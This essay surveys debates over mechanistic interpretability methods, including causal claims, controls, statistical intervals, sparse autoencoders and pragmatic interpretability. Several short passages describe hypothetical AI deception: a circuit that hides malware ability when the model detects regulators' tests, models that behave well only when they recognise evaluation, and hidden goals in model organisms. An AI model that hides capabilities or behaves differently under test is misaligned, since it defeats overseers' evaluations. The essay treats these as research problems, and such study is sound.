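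Their case study of introspection is better evidence that philosophy changed results, which a citation doesn't show. Early studies measured only whether language models described themselves accurately, but a model could do that by relying on what its training text says about similar models. The philosopher Robert Long proposed tests that control for this, then worked with interpretability researchers on an experiment. They counted a model as having privileged access to itself only if it predicted its own behaviour better than a second model trained on its outputs. After Anthropic researchers tested whether models notice states that an experimenter injects into them, Lederman and Mahowald argued that the results showed a model noticing that something had changed, without direct access to what it was.

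A stronger objection is that interpretability researchers can do the philosophy themselves. Wang and colleagues tested whether heads in the indirect object circuit pass on a name or a position. This is a question about content, though they did not use the philosophers' vocabulary. Williams and colleagues reply that philosophical training makes such distinctions easier to find and saves researchers from reinventing them. That reply supports collaboration but does not show that the field needs it.

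### Four requirements for an explanation

Ayonrinde and Jaburi define what makes an explanation of a network a valid piece of mechanistic interpretability. It has to meet four requirements.

| Requirement | Meaning | An explanation that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Model-level | It concerns the network, not the software around it. | A chatbot gave a wrong date because its search tool returned an old page. |
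| Ontic | It refers to real entities. | A pen fell because the aether pushed it. |
| Causal-mechanistic | It gives a continuous chain of steps from cause to effect. | A rod expanded because all metals expand when heated. |
| Falsifiable | It makes predictions that a test could contradict. | A head "helps with geography" in some way that nobody specifies. |

These requirements define a kind of explanation but don't establish whether an explanation is true or useful. Ayonrinde and Jaburi think that work outside their definition, such as reading a model's written reasoning, may also be valuable.

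The made-up paper measures the network's own logits, names a real component and makes a testable claim. But it doesn't explain how the head obtains its information or how later layers turn it into a word, so its causal chain has gaps. Read strictly, the third requirement would exclude most circuit studies, since even the indirect object circuit leaves out parts that matter. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept elsewhere that the right level of precision depends on what an explanation is for. They could consistently say that the acceptable gaps depend on this too, which would make "causal-mechanistic" a matter of degree.

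Their goal is explanatory faithfulness, which means that an explanation's steps match the network's. For the made-up paper, the explanation would have to predict the activations before and after head 16.9. They suggest that the account of how a small network learned modular addition meets this standard, and note that some other explanations do less well when researchers check them layer by layer.

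Nobody can compare an explanation directly with the network's "true" one, so Ayonrinde and Jaburi adapt the no-miracles argument from the philosophy of science. Defenders of scientific realism argue that it would be a miracle if theories far from the truth made so many successful new predictions. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue similarly that an explanation that predicts a network's activations very well at every layer is probably close to how the network works. The argument works only if false explanations rarely succeed, and the flexible alignments that fitted untrained networks violated that condition. Researchers who rely on the argument therefore need to show that their method would have failed on a network that works differently.

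Two explanations can also meet all four requirements yet contradict each other. In *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), Ayonrinde and Jaburi give the example of two teams who studied the same algorithmic task and proposed inconsistent mechanisms for the same model. To help choose between such explanations, the paper collects "explanatory virtues" from several traditions in the philosophy of science. A good explanation fits the data it was built on (accuracy) and predicts new data (fruitfulness). It should also be simple, connect separate observations and appeal to general principles where possible.

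Another virtue, from the physicist David Deutsch, is being hard to vary. An explanation E has it if small edits to E do not raise the score

$$hv(E) = \log P(\text{data} \mid E) - k(E)$$

where k(E) measures the explanation's complexity. Suppose that it takes 20 bits to write down the hypothesis that head 16.9 carries the country, and that the patching results have a log-probability of −20 under it. The score is −40. Adding "except for island nations" costs 8 more bits. If the exception raises the log-probability to −17, the score falls to −45, and the exception is only a patch to save the hypothesis. If it raises the log-probability to −8, the score improves to −36, and the exception belongs in the explanation.

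This is a precise version of a complaint that scientists often make informally. But "the head carries the country" implies no probabilities for results without a model of how large the effects should be. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also acknowledge that different measures of simplicity can rank explanations differently. They find that current methods tend to neglect simplicity and the virtues that connect observations. They are most hopeful about compact proofs, which use an explanation of a network to prove a guarantee about its performance.

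It is also unclear how reliably simplicity indicates that an explanation of a trained network is true. Claude 3.5 Haiku adds numbers by two routes, which is messier than the rule people learn at school. Anyone who judged explanations only by simplicity and accuracy on the original prompts would have chosen the smaller indirect object circuit, which omits the backup name movers.

### Matching the claim to the rung

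The proposal from Joshi and colleagues requires less theory of explanation. They ask researchers to work out which rung of Pearl's hierarchy their evidence reaches and to make no claim that belongs to a higher one. Applied to head 16.9, the rungs look like this:

| Rung | Question | What a positive result supports | What it does not support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Can a probe read the country from the head's output? | The country is decodable there. | The model uses it there. |
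| Intervention | Does overwriting the output change the answers? | Changing this head changes answers under the tested conditions. | This head is the mechanism, or the effect extends to other prompts. |
| Counterfactual | On the one prompt where the model answered "Sydney", what change would have produced "Canberra"? | That change would have corrected this answer. | The same change would correct other answers. |

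If h is the head's output and y is the answer, the two are associated when P(y | h) differs from P(y), while P(y | do(h = h′)) is the distribution of y when an intervention sets h to h′.

Joshi and colleagues consider counterfactual claims largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. In medicine, counterfactuals can't be checked directly because a doctor cannot both give a patient a drug and withhold it at the same time. In a network, a researcher can run the same prompt twice and overwrite an activation the second time, so she can check directly what that change does. Counterfactuals about meaning, such as what the model would have answered if it had represented the user as a doctor, are harder to test because she has to know which change to the activations corresponds to "the user is a doctor" and nothing else.

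Joshi and colleagues also apply the hierarchy to methods. When a language model writes a label for an autoencoder feature, researchers usually score the label by how well it predicts where the feature will be active in new text. These scores are evidence of association, and they can be high even for random structure. Ablating a circuit provides evidence at the second rung, but Joshi and colleagues hold that it does not show that the circuit is the only location of the behaviour.

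They also ask for an estimand, an intervention class and an equivalence class, because several hypotheses may predict the same result even at the right rung. The estimand is the exact quantity that would answer the question. For the made-up paper, it could be the average patching score over all pairs of countries in a stated list. The intervention class is the set of changes that the researchers consider. In this case, that is replacing the head's output with its value for another country rather than setting it to zero. The equivalence class contains all the hypotheses that researchers cannot distinguish using the evidence.

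Joshi and colleagues illustrate the last idea with a type of autoencoder that learns from pairs of texts that differ in some concepts. Under its assumptions, it provably recovers the concepts that vary. But it cannot separate sentiment from topic if the two always change together in the training pairs. Similarly, the country and capital hypotheses in the made-up paper belong to one equivalence class until the researchers add prompts about languages.

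### Validation and identification

Lin and Liu want papers to follow econometrics and state their identification assumptions, the conditions that must hold for a result to single out one causal explanation. For example, if people who took a job-training course later earned more than people who did not, the difference measures the effect of the course only if the two groups would have earned the same without it and one person's training did not affect another's wages. Economists disagree about whether such conditions hold in a given case, but their papers are expected to state them, so critics know which assumptions to dispute.

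Lin and Liu distinguish identification from validation. A validation score measures what changed when the researchers intervened. Identification requires a reason why that change supports the proposed mechanism rather than another one. They argue that interpretability papers often present validation as if it were identification.

| Method | Typical validation score | Assumption the score does not test |
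|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | Change in the logit difference | The patch does not act through a route that is normally idle, and the chosen parts cover every route. |
| Steering with autoencoder features | Change in behaviour | The features are the model's own units and do not split into simpler ones. |
| Causal abstraction | Interchange intervention accuracy | The search found a real alignment, not one that it produced itself. |
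| Probing with ablation | Damage after ablation | The model keeps the information in the part that the researchers removed. |

The assumptions in the first three rows can fail, as they did for Makelov and colleagues' diagonal patch, the Einstein feature and the flexible alignments.

Under the proposed norm, a paper should state in its abstract whether it makes a causal claim or only reports an association. If the claim is causal, the abstract should also name the strategy used to identify it. The main text should list the assumptions in a numbered section, with reasons to believe each one. The researchers should test each core assumption, show how the conclusions would change if it were false, or say what finding would count against it. They should also discuss what would remain of the paper if the key assumptions failed.

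### What the audit found

Lin and Liu checked whether ten papers already do this, including well-known studies of circuits, autoencoders, causal abstraction and probing. None had a section on identification assumptions. Six discussed some assumptions, and four stated none. Five treated a validation score as causal support without separating the two, three separated them partly, and two separated them clearly. The last two were both critiques of existing methods, one by Makelov and colleagues.

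Lin and Liu selected the papers deliberately, and one person coded them all, so the counts cannot show how common the problem is. Some of the codes are also debatable. For example, Lin and Liu record no test of falsifiability in the indirect object paper, but Wang and colleagues searched for sets of heads whose removal would expose gaps in their circuit, found such sets and reported them. They also discovered the backup heads, the kind of parallel route that one of Lin and Liu's assumptions concerns. The paper does not, however, list which conclusions depend on there being no other such routes.

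In a second audit, two coders independently labelled 30 papers and again found no dedicated section on assumptions, but they saw only titles, abstracts and details such as the year and venue. Abstracts rarely describe a paper's sections, so this result is weak evidence about the main texts. Lin and Liu defend the method as a check on the part of a paper that readers see first. That defence is reasonable for the requirement about abstracts, but not for the requirement about a numbered section.

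The coders also agreed poorly on how far the papers disclosed their assumptions. They gave the same label 57% of the time. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, subtracts the agreement one would expect by chance. Here that was about 42%, so

$$\kappa = \frac{0.57 - 0.42}{1 - 0.42} \approx 0.26$$

where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 no better than chance. On whether papers substituted validation for identification, kappa was 0.43. The number of papers that did so was 19 or 26, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved the disagreements.

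They interpret the low agreement as support for their proposal, because clearly stated assumptions would be easy to code. Unclear assumptions may be part of the explanation, but the coders disagreed about whether informal remarks on a study's limitations count as partial disclosure, which the coding rules should have settled. The audits show that ten prominent papers had no dedicated section on assumptions, but not how often researchers discuss the same assumptions under other names.

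Lin and Liu anticipate the objection that such sections would become boilerplate, and ask reviewers to distinguish substantive assumptions from perfunctory ones. They exempt papers that avoid causal language, so a researcher could easily avoid the requirement by replacing "causes" with "is involved in" and still leave readers with the same impression.

### Controls and confidence intervals

Two later proposals, both from 2026, deal with the scores themselves. In one of them, *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) asks researchers to pair every positive result with a control that would reveal whether it is spurious. The control should resemble the real intervention as closely as possible but carry no information about the variable being tested. Only the amount by which the real intervention's score exceeds the control's counts as evidence.

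The made-up paper needs such a control because a patch from any other country might lower the logit of "Berlin" by removing Germany. In the earlier invented example, the France patch moved the logit difference from −4 to +1, halfway to the clean run's +6, for a score of 0.5. Suppose that a patch from a Spain run, which contains nothing about France, moves the difference to −2.5. Its score is (−2.5 + 4)/10 = 0.15, so only the remaining 0.35 of the France patch's score depends on the patch having come from France.

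Eftekharizadeh tested the standard on a harder question, whether a model's explanation of its own answer draws on what caused the answer. Each multiple-choice question came with a sentence saying that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. This raised the rate at which three models chose that option by 64 to 68 percentage points, but their explanations almost never mentioned the expert. Eftekharizadeh then looked for signs that the models still used the cue internally while writing their explanations.

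In the most promising case, a direction in the activations predicted the cue with an R² of 0.95, where 1 is perfect. Intervening on it had a clearly larger effect than intervening on a random direction of matched geometry. Many researchers would have stopped there, but Eftekharizadeh also ran the same fitting procedure on scrambled cue labels, and the resulting direction reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect. Most of the effect therefore came from the procedure and the location, not from the cue's identity.

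A failed control shows only that the claim is not established, since the model might use the cue through a route that nobody tested. A passed control isn't conclusive either. In a fourth model, one measure passed, but the real and control interventions had changed the activations by different amounts. Eftekharizadeh reported this problem along with the pass and did not tighten the criterion afterwards. The study also fixed its methods in advance and used the final test data once, because trying methods until one passes is a search rather than a test.

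*Certified Interventional Fidelity*, by the biostatistician Amir Asiaee, addresses how precisely a score has been measured. It treats a patching score as an estimate of an average over a stated population of prompts and interventions. If the scores lie between 0 and 1 and the researchers fix the number of tests n in advance, then with 95% confidence the true average lies within

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/0.05)}{2n}}$$

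of the measured one. For 1,000 pairs of prompts, this is 0.043. The made-up paper, however, reports the best head out of all those it tried, and the best of many noisy scores tends to be too high. If the model has 384 heads, a simple correction divides the 0.05 by 384, and the margin grows to 0.069. The paper could then report a score between 0.43 and 0.57.

Researchers also tend to check results during an experiment and stop when the evidence looks good, which makes ordinary confidence intervals too optimistic. Asiaee uses intervals that stay valid however often someone checks. In GPT-2 small, about 100 prompts were enough for the best of these intervals to confirm that 13 attention heads restored at least 90% of the model's performance on the indirect object task.

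Three name-mover heads alone passed the same threshold after 110 prompts, with an estimated recovery of 0.964, compared with 0.972 for all 13. A tight interval around 0.964 shows that the patch works, but not that the three heads are the whole mechanism, because Wang and colleagues had found 26 heads with seven different roles. Asiaee says the method solves the problem of estimation but not that of identification.

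The choice of interventions can also matter more than the width of the interval. Asiaee reduced a layer of an image classifier from 512 units to 256 and compared the two networks while swapping values between inputs. The networks agreed 99% of the time when each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, but 69% when the chance was 50%. The method also requires raising scores below 0 to 0 and lowering scores above 1 to 1. A head that scores 0.6 on half the prompts and −0.6 on the other half has an average of 0, but its average becomes 0.3 after this change. Researchers looking for heads that work against the right answer should therefore report the original scores too.

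### The sentence rewritten

With invented results for the extra experiments, the made-up paper could replace "Head 16.9 represents the capital and causes the model to name it" with this:

> On 1,000 pairs of prompts of the form "The capital of X is", we replaced head 16.9's output with its value from the other country's run. This closed 50% of the gap in logit difference on average (95% interval 43% to 57%, corrected for choosing the best of 384 heads). Values from a third country closed 15%. In prompts about official languages, the same patch moved answers towards the other country's language, so we think the head carries the country, not its capital. We conclude that the head contributes to the answer on prompts like these, assuming the patch does not activate a pathway that is inactive in ordinary runs. If it does, patching still controls the answer, but the head may contribute nothing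 normally. We do not know how the head obtains the country or how later layers use it.

| Part of the new version | Proposal behind it | Field it draws on |
|---|---|---|
| The head carries the country, not the capital | Williams and colleagues | Philosophy of representation |
| The missing steps before and after the head | Ayonrinde and Jaburi | Philosophy of science |
| "On prompts like these" | Joshi and colleagues | Causal inference |
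| The assumption, and what follows if it is false | Lin and Liu | Causal inference |
| The third country | Eftekharizadeh | Experimental design |
| The interval | *Certified Interventional Fidelity* | Statistics |

The new version is at least eight times as long and makes a weaker claim. Most of the added text could go in a methods section, but the change from "represents the capital" to "contributes to the answer" belongs in the abstract.

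### Where the proposals pull apart

The proposals differ on what researchers should do when two explanations survive every test. Ayonrinde and Jaburi recommend preferring the one with more explanatory virtues, such as simplicity, while Joshi and colleagues recommend reporting only what the two share. This disagreement reflects a dispute over whether a network has one true decomposition. Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that it has a single underlying explanation, which Williams and colleagues doubt. The two recommendations can still be combined. Simplicity is a good reason to test one hypothesis before another, but if no test has separated them, a paper that reports only the simpler one misleads readers about the evidence.

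The standards also differ in how they treat modest claims. Joshi and colleagues and Lin and Liu are satisfied if a paper claims no more than it has shown, so a researcher can meet their standards by writing only "patching this head changes the answer." Under Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition, that sentence isn't yet a mechanistic explanation, because it leaves out the chain of steps. Following only the first rule could fill the field with correct statements that explain little, though following only the second would encourage researchers to guess at missing steps.

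Causal inference and statistics are enough for much of the rewriting, such as adding a third country, correcting for 384 comparisons or stating that a patch may have worked through a normally inactive pathway. Philosophy is needed when a paper claims that a part represents something, that an explanation is the right one, or that a circuit is deceptive.

Williams and colleagues illustrate the last case with three imaginary circuits. One hides a model's ability to write malware when the model detects a regulator's tests. Another withholds the home addresses of public figures. The third withholds a diagnosis from a user who describes chest pain and sends them to emergency care. Ablation experiments with equally good controls and equally narrow intervals might show that each circuit conceals information the model has. A developer should remove the first and keep the other two because of who has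 a right to the information and whose interests the concealment serves.

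## How have interpretability researchers responded?

Interpretability researchers have rarely answered the philosophers point by point. Williams and colleagues observe that philosophers increasingly engage with the field, but its researchers seldom draw on philosophy. Their response is easier to find in how they describe the field's problems, how they test their claims and which projects they have dropped.

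### Problems the field lists for itself

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a survey of what researchers in the field still cannot do, contains the fullest admission that philosophical questions remain open. Its 29 authors include Heimersheim and Nanda, who wrote the guide to activation patching, and Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, who showed how much faithfulness scores depend on the experimenter's choices.

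In the survey's discussion of social and philosophical problems, Sharkey and colleagues acknowledge that the field has not settled its goals, definitions or criteria for success, and that studies often don't compare their results with baselines from simpler methods. They also discuss the tension between wanting to understand networks and the engineer's view, which values the field for what it helps people do.

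They try to satisfy both sides with their own definition. They define understanding a network's decision-making as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve other practical goals. This makes understanding testable, but it still matters whether the account of the mechanisms is true, because someone who steers a model successfully while believing a false account of how it works has achieved a practical goal without using knowledge of the mechanism.

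Sharkey and colleagues divide reverse engineering into decomposing a network, describing what the parts do, and validating the descriptions. If validation fails, they say, researchers must improve either the decomposition or the description. A failed test doesn't show which one needs improving. If head 16.9 did not behave as a "capital" head should, the label might be wrong, or the head might be the wrong unit to label.

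They contrast this approach with starting from a human concept and searching the network for it, which is riskier when networks and people solve problems differently. Some image classifiers, for example, recognise elephants more by skin texture than by shape, and identify fish partly by the fingers of the person holding them. A researcher who searched such a network for the concept of a fish might find a good match without realising that it relies partly on fingers.

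### Four meanings of "mechanistic"

Part of the disagreement about what the field has shown comes from its name. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) distinguishes four uses of "mechanistic", only one of which requires a causal claim. The table applies them to the study of relative clauses in BERT, in which researchers trained probes to find clause boundaries and then edited the representations the probes had identified.

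| Use of "mechanistic" | What it covers | The probes alone | The edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow technical | Work that finds causal mechanisms inside a network | No | Yes |
| Broad technical | Any work that describes a network's internals | Yes | Yes |
| Narrow cultural | Work by members of the mechanistic interpretability community | Depends on who did it | Depends on who did it |
| Broad cultural | All interpretability research, especially on language models | Yes | Yes |

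Saphra and Wiegreffe note that recent work called "mechanistic interpretability" rarely mentions causality, so a reader can't infer from the label that a paper contains causal evidence.

Even the narrow technical use is less demanding than many philosophers' definitions. It takes "mechanism" from causal modelling, where a mechanism is a function that turns some variables into others, such as the equation that computes H₂ from H₁ in the small network with three equations. Machamer and colleagues would also want to know the parts, their activities and their organisation. Some interpretability researchers, including Geiger and Mueller, have proposed a stricter definition that comes closer to this, requiring an explanation to trace the complete causal path from input to output.

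Saphra and Wiegreffe show that the stricter definition would exclude most of the field's early work. Given "ABABA", a language model can predict "B" using induction heads, which attend to what followed an earlier "A". To meet the stricter definition, a researcher would also have to explain how the model recognises the repeating pattern and how it turns the heads' output into a prediction.

The history behind the four uses helps explain why researchers repeat old mistakes. Chris Olah coined the term around 2020 to distinguish the study of circuits from saliency methods, which highlight the pixels that most influenced an image classifier. When his group and others moved to language models, they entered a field where natural language processing researchers had been working since at least 2016. Saphra and Wiegreffe argue that the newcomers often reinvented those researchers' methods and repeated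 their debates, including the one about correlation and causation. They point out that popular tutorials often start their account of the literature in 2021 or 2022.

By 2019, several studies had found that badly designed probes seemed to extract more information from random word representations than from trained ones. In 2025, Sutter and colleagues found a similar weakness in flexible alignments by experimenting on untrained networks. A researcher who knew the probing literature would have had a reason to run that control from the start.

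### Better tests, with and without philosophy

Freiesleben and Harding ask for evidence that a network uses the information a probe finds. Many interpretability researchers have addressed this philosophical concern without mentioning philosophy, often by intervening on the network. Saphra and Wiegreffe note that recent studies of attention heads validate their findings causally more often than earlier ones did.

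The survey by Sharkey and colleagues lists other ways to validate a description, such as testing its predictions, trying to use it for a practical task, and running the method on a benchmark or a model organism. A model organism is a network that researchers build or train to have a particular property, so that they can check whether a method finds it. Jonas and Kording tested the methods of neuroscience in much the same way by applying them to a microprocessor. A method could fail this kind of test, so passing counts in its favor, although a planted mechanism may be easier to find than one that arises in training without anyone intending it.

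Researchers less often draw directly on philosophy, but some have done so outside the studies of introspection. Marks and Tegmark, for example, built their datasets and chose their interventions partly in response to Levinstein and Herrmann's criticism of truth probes. Williams and colleagues regard this as a philosophical critique that changed an experiment. Philosophy benefited too, because Levinstein and Herrmann's requirement of use could be applied to the better experiments.

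Two large machine learning conferences, ICML and ICLR, have also included such work. In 2024, ICML's workshop on mechanistic interpretability gave an honourable mention to Mueller's paper on redundant causes, and in 2026 ICML hosted a workshop on philosophy and machine learning. ICLR accepted the critiques by Makelov and colleagues and by Méloux and colleagues.

These are signs that reviewers will accept criticism of the field's methods, but not that they will require every paper to meet a standard. No major conference appears to require papers to state their identification assumptions, and no leading laboratory appears to have adopted the rule for its own papers. Lin and Liu's proposal is recent, so its absence from review forms is weak evidence that researchers reject it.

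The two communities that Saphra and Wiegreffe described have at least begun to write together. Saphra co-wrote the November 2026 review *Understanding AI from the Inside* with other specialists in natural language processing and with AI safety researchers such as Yoshua Bengio.

### After the sparse autoencoder results

In March 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind announced that they were giving sparse autoencoders a lower priority. Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott describe the decision in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), an essay for the online magazine AI Frontiers. When the DeepMind researchers used autoencoders to detect harmful intent in users' messages, a simple baseline did better.

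The result concerns detection, so the features could still play a part in the model's calculations. But it is evidence against the larger hope that autoencoders recover the units a model uses, because one would expect those units to detect harmful messages at least as well as a simple method does.

Lee Sharkey, first author of the survey of open problems, took the result as a sign that the field was entering a crisis. *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* (Sharkey, 2025) uses Thomas Kuhn's account of how sciences change. In this account, scientists working within a paradigm use shared concepts, methods and standards to solve puzzles. Unsolved anomalies pile up until researchers begin to question the foundations, turn to philosophy and look for a new paradigm.

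People often call mechanistic interpretability "pre-paradigmatic", meaning that it has no shared framework yet. Sharkey disagrees, arguing that the field inherited one from computational neuroscience and from connectionism, the study of artificial neural networks as models of the mind. Neuroscientists had long thought that groups of neurons represent things jointly, and had damaged or stimulated parts of the brain to see what changed. Sharkey divides the field's history into two waves. The first studied single neurons and ran into trouble because many of them respond to unrelated things. The second began around 2022 and tried to explain this problem with superposition and solve it with sparse autoencoders.

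Philosophers would recognise several of the anomalies Sharkey lists for the second wave of mechanistic interpretability. The field has no satisfactory definition of a feature, small dictionaries miss features, and the features in large ones split into simpler parts. Sharkey tentatively suggests decomposing a network's weights instead of its activations. Researchers using this method, called parameter decomposition, look for components that add up exactly to the original weights. They prefer sets of components from which they can remove as many as possible on any given input without changing the output.

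A tiny example shows what this preference does. Suppose that a layer multiplies its input by the matrix W, and consider two ways of splitting it:

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&3\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&3\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&2\end{pmatrix}$$

For the input (1, 0), the output is (2, 0). In the first split, the first component produces this output by itself, so the second can be deleted. In the second split, the components produce (1, 1) and (1, −1), so the output is right only if both are present. The method would choose the first split if inputs like (1, 0) and (0, 1) are typical.

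The components must sum to W, so none can be missing in the way that features can be missing from a dictionary. Sharkey also argues that this constraint limits how finely the components can split. But infinitely many sets of components sum to W, and the choice among them rests on a preference for few, simple components. That preference needs the same defence as Ayonrinde and Jaburi's use of simplicity to choose between explanations. Sharkey conceded in June 2025 that existing versions were not yet robust or scalable enough to show that the idea works in practice.

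Others doubt that Kuhn's vocabulary resolves much. Adam Shai, commenting on the post, suggested that people who call the field pre-paradigmatic often mean only that it lacks a good paradigm, and Sharkey replied that the question might have little bearing on what researchers should do. An earlier post, *mech interp lacks good paradigms*, imagines researchers who find a quantity that rises both when a system gets warmer and when two separate gases mix. They conclude that it "must be polysemantic", the field's word for a neuron with several unrelated meanings. But entropy behaves this way, and it is a single quantity. Likewise, a neuron that seems to respond to unrelated things may be responding to one thing for which researchers have no concept.

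### Judging methods by their usefulness

Neel Nanda, who leads the interpretability team at Google DeepMind, was the first author of the study of modular addition, which is still among the most complete explanations of any trained network. By 2025 he no longer expected to explain large models in that way, and he told the 80,000 Hours podcast that he had become "a big convert to probes" because they are simple and they work.

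Nanda (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, writes that his team changed direction because ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models had made disappointing progress, and because most existing techniques struggled with the behaviours that now matter, which involve large models acting over many steps. He recommends that researchers choose a goal that matters for safety and, to avoid fooling themselves, find a proxy task that measures progress towards it. He also recommends starting with the simplest methods, such as prompting or reading the model's written reasoning, and developing something more complicated only when those fail.

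A severe test has the same purpose, and some of his examples come close to being one, but they test different kinds of claim.

| Nanda's proxy task | What a success supports |
|---|---|
| Find the hidden goal of a model organism | A claim about what the model is pursuing, which researchers can check because they know the answer |
| Stop emergent misalignment (broad misbehaviour that follows training on a narrow task) without changing the training data | A control claim |
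| Predict which changes to a prompt will stop an unwanted behaviour | A claim about causes in the prompt, which may say nothing about the network's internals |

For some purposes, an interpretability method only has to be useful, and it doesn't matter whether its causal claims are true. The talk *State of Interpretability & Ideas for Scaling Up* distinguishes three abilities that interpretability might offer: predicting, controlling and understanding models. A company that wants to flag French text, for example, can train a classifier on a model's activations, even if the model itself doesn't use the information the classifier relies on. The company only needs future texts to resemble the ones it tested.

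Whether success on a proxy task carries over to the real goal depends on why the method succeeded, which is a causal question. When researchers claim that it does carry over, the pragmatic approach postpones this question. Suppose that a probe catches 95 of 100 deceptive answers in a test where the deceptive answers also happened to be long. If the probe detects length, it will miss short lies, and the test score won't reveal the problem. Researchers could add short lies to the test, but they can't anticipate every difference between the test and a future model, and Nanda worries about the ones they miss.

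Causal questions can return early in pragmatic interpretability, as Nanda's own example shows. In a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), he cites Anthropic's work on a Claude Sonnet model's awareness of being evaluated, in which simple steering was more effective than complex methods. Researchers might use steering to suppress a model's recognition that it is being tested, and find that it then behaves worse. This is alarming if the model had been behaving well because it recognised the test, but much less so if the steering disturbed the model in some other way. The usefulness of the result depends on which explanation is right, and to find out, researchers need at least to compare the effect with that of steering by the same amount in other directions.

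None of this supports returning to complete reverse engineering. A researcher who starts from a practical question can defend only the causal claims needed to answer it. Nanda also accepts curiosity-driven projects, provided that researchers limit the time they spend on them and then validate their findings on a proxy task.

### Who an explanation is for

Nanda's position also depends on his goals. In a conversation with Been Kim, a colleague at Google DeepMind, about explaining AI systems, he distinguished between the aims of controlling powerful future systems, preventing harm from present ones, and learning about intelligence. Kim was more interested in what a user gains, and compared a language model to a teacher, who explains better after finding out what the student doesn't know.

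*Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt, Nanda and colleagues, 2025) proposes explaining models through extended conversation, in which the model works out what the user understands and helps the user form a better picture of the model. Traditional methods examine a network's internals but don't use its ability to explain.

Researchers can test whether such a conversation works by checking whether users get better at predicting what the model will do. But an explanation can improve predictions in ordinary cases and still be wrong about the cause, and a model that was trying to mislead its users would give unreliable explanations on exactly the points that matter. One of Nanda's main goals is to interpret possibly deceptive models robustly, and he doesn't expect this approach to be the best way to do that.

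Josh Batson, a researcher at Anthropic, distinguished explanation from interpretability differently in an interview with Lawfare, a publication on law and security. He uses "explanation" for an account that makes sense to people but need not be causally correct, whereas in interpretability the priority is what is "almost like mechanistically correct". By that usage, Kim and colleagues are improving explanations, and users' satisfaction with them would not be evidence about the network.

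### Can a complex system have a mechanism?

Hendrycks and Hiscott think mechanistic interpretability is likely to fail. Their essay compares AI models to the weather and to living things, in which huge numbers of parts interact weakly and produce patterns that no single part has. Meteorologists don't follow individual molecules, and few psychologists explain a person's behaviour neuron by neuron. People often can't explain their own choices. A driver may be unable to say why she chose one parking space over another, because many small influences affected her choice.

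They also argue that advanced models are too large for any explanation a person can grasp to capture their behaviour. The weights of such a model take up terabytes, while an explanation of that kind takes up perhaps a kilobyte, about a billion times less. If so short a description were enough, they reason, engineers could have built a far smaller model. They conclude that any short explanation must leave things out, and that it will leave out the unusual cases, where the risks often lie.

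Williams and colleagues answer the comparison with complex systems in a footnote, using their point about levels in biology. They argue that higher-level mechanisms are as real as lower-level ones, so researchers can look for mechanisms without having to explain a model neuron by neuron. They conclude that researchers can dismiss the charge of reductionism. Their point is correct, though limited, since the storm that a meteorologist describes has parts, activities and organisation, even though the parts are masses of air.

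The same reply answers another of Hendrycks and Hiscott's points. They note that models often keep their overall behaviour when researchers remove entire layers, and infer that the organisation among components matters more than any component alone. But the new mechanists include organisation in their definition of a mechanism. The removals are evidence against the simpler claim that a behaviour belongs to one layer, which the backup heads in GPT-2 small had already made doubtful.

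The footnote doesn't address the argument from size. That argument is strong against anyone who hopes to explain a whole model in a page, but weaker against an explanation of a single behaviour. The account of how GPT-2 small picks the indirect object fits in a paragraph, but that doesn't mean GPT-2 could be reduced to a paragraph, because the account leaves out everything else the model does. The worry about unusual cases is harder to answer. The circuit in that account often failed on individual prompts, so even a good explanation of one behaviour missed some exceptions.

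Hendrycks and Hiscott also appeal to the field's record, which they describe as high investment with almost no returns. Some of their examples are fair. They report that DeepMind researchers needed months of intensive work to find components involved in one task in the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model, and that these components did worse when the task's format changed slightly. They also cite saliency maps, some of which barely change when researchers randomise layers of the network. But Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish the study of circuits from methods like these, so their failure is a poor argument against mechanistic interpretability in the narrow sense.

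As an alternative, they recommend representation engineering, which treats patterns of activity across many neurons as the basic unit and identifies, amplifies or suppresses them. They say it has made models more honest and harder to attack. This is also mechanistic interpretability in the broad technical sense, and Sharkey and colleagues include such work in their survey. As with other kinds of steering, the question remains whether the model uses the amplified pattern when it is honest without intervention.
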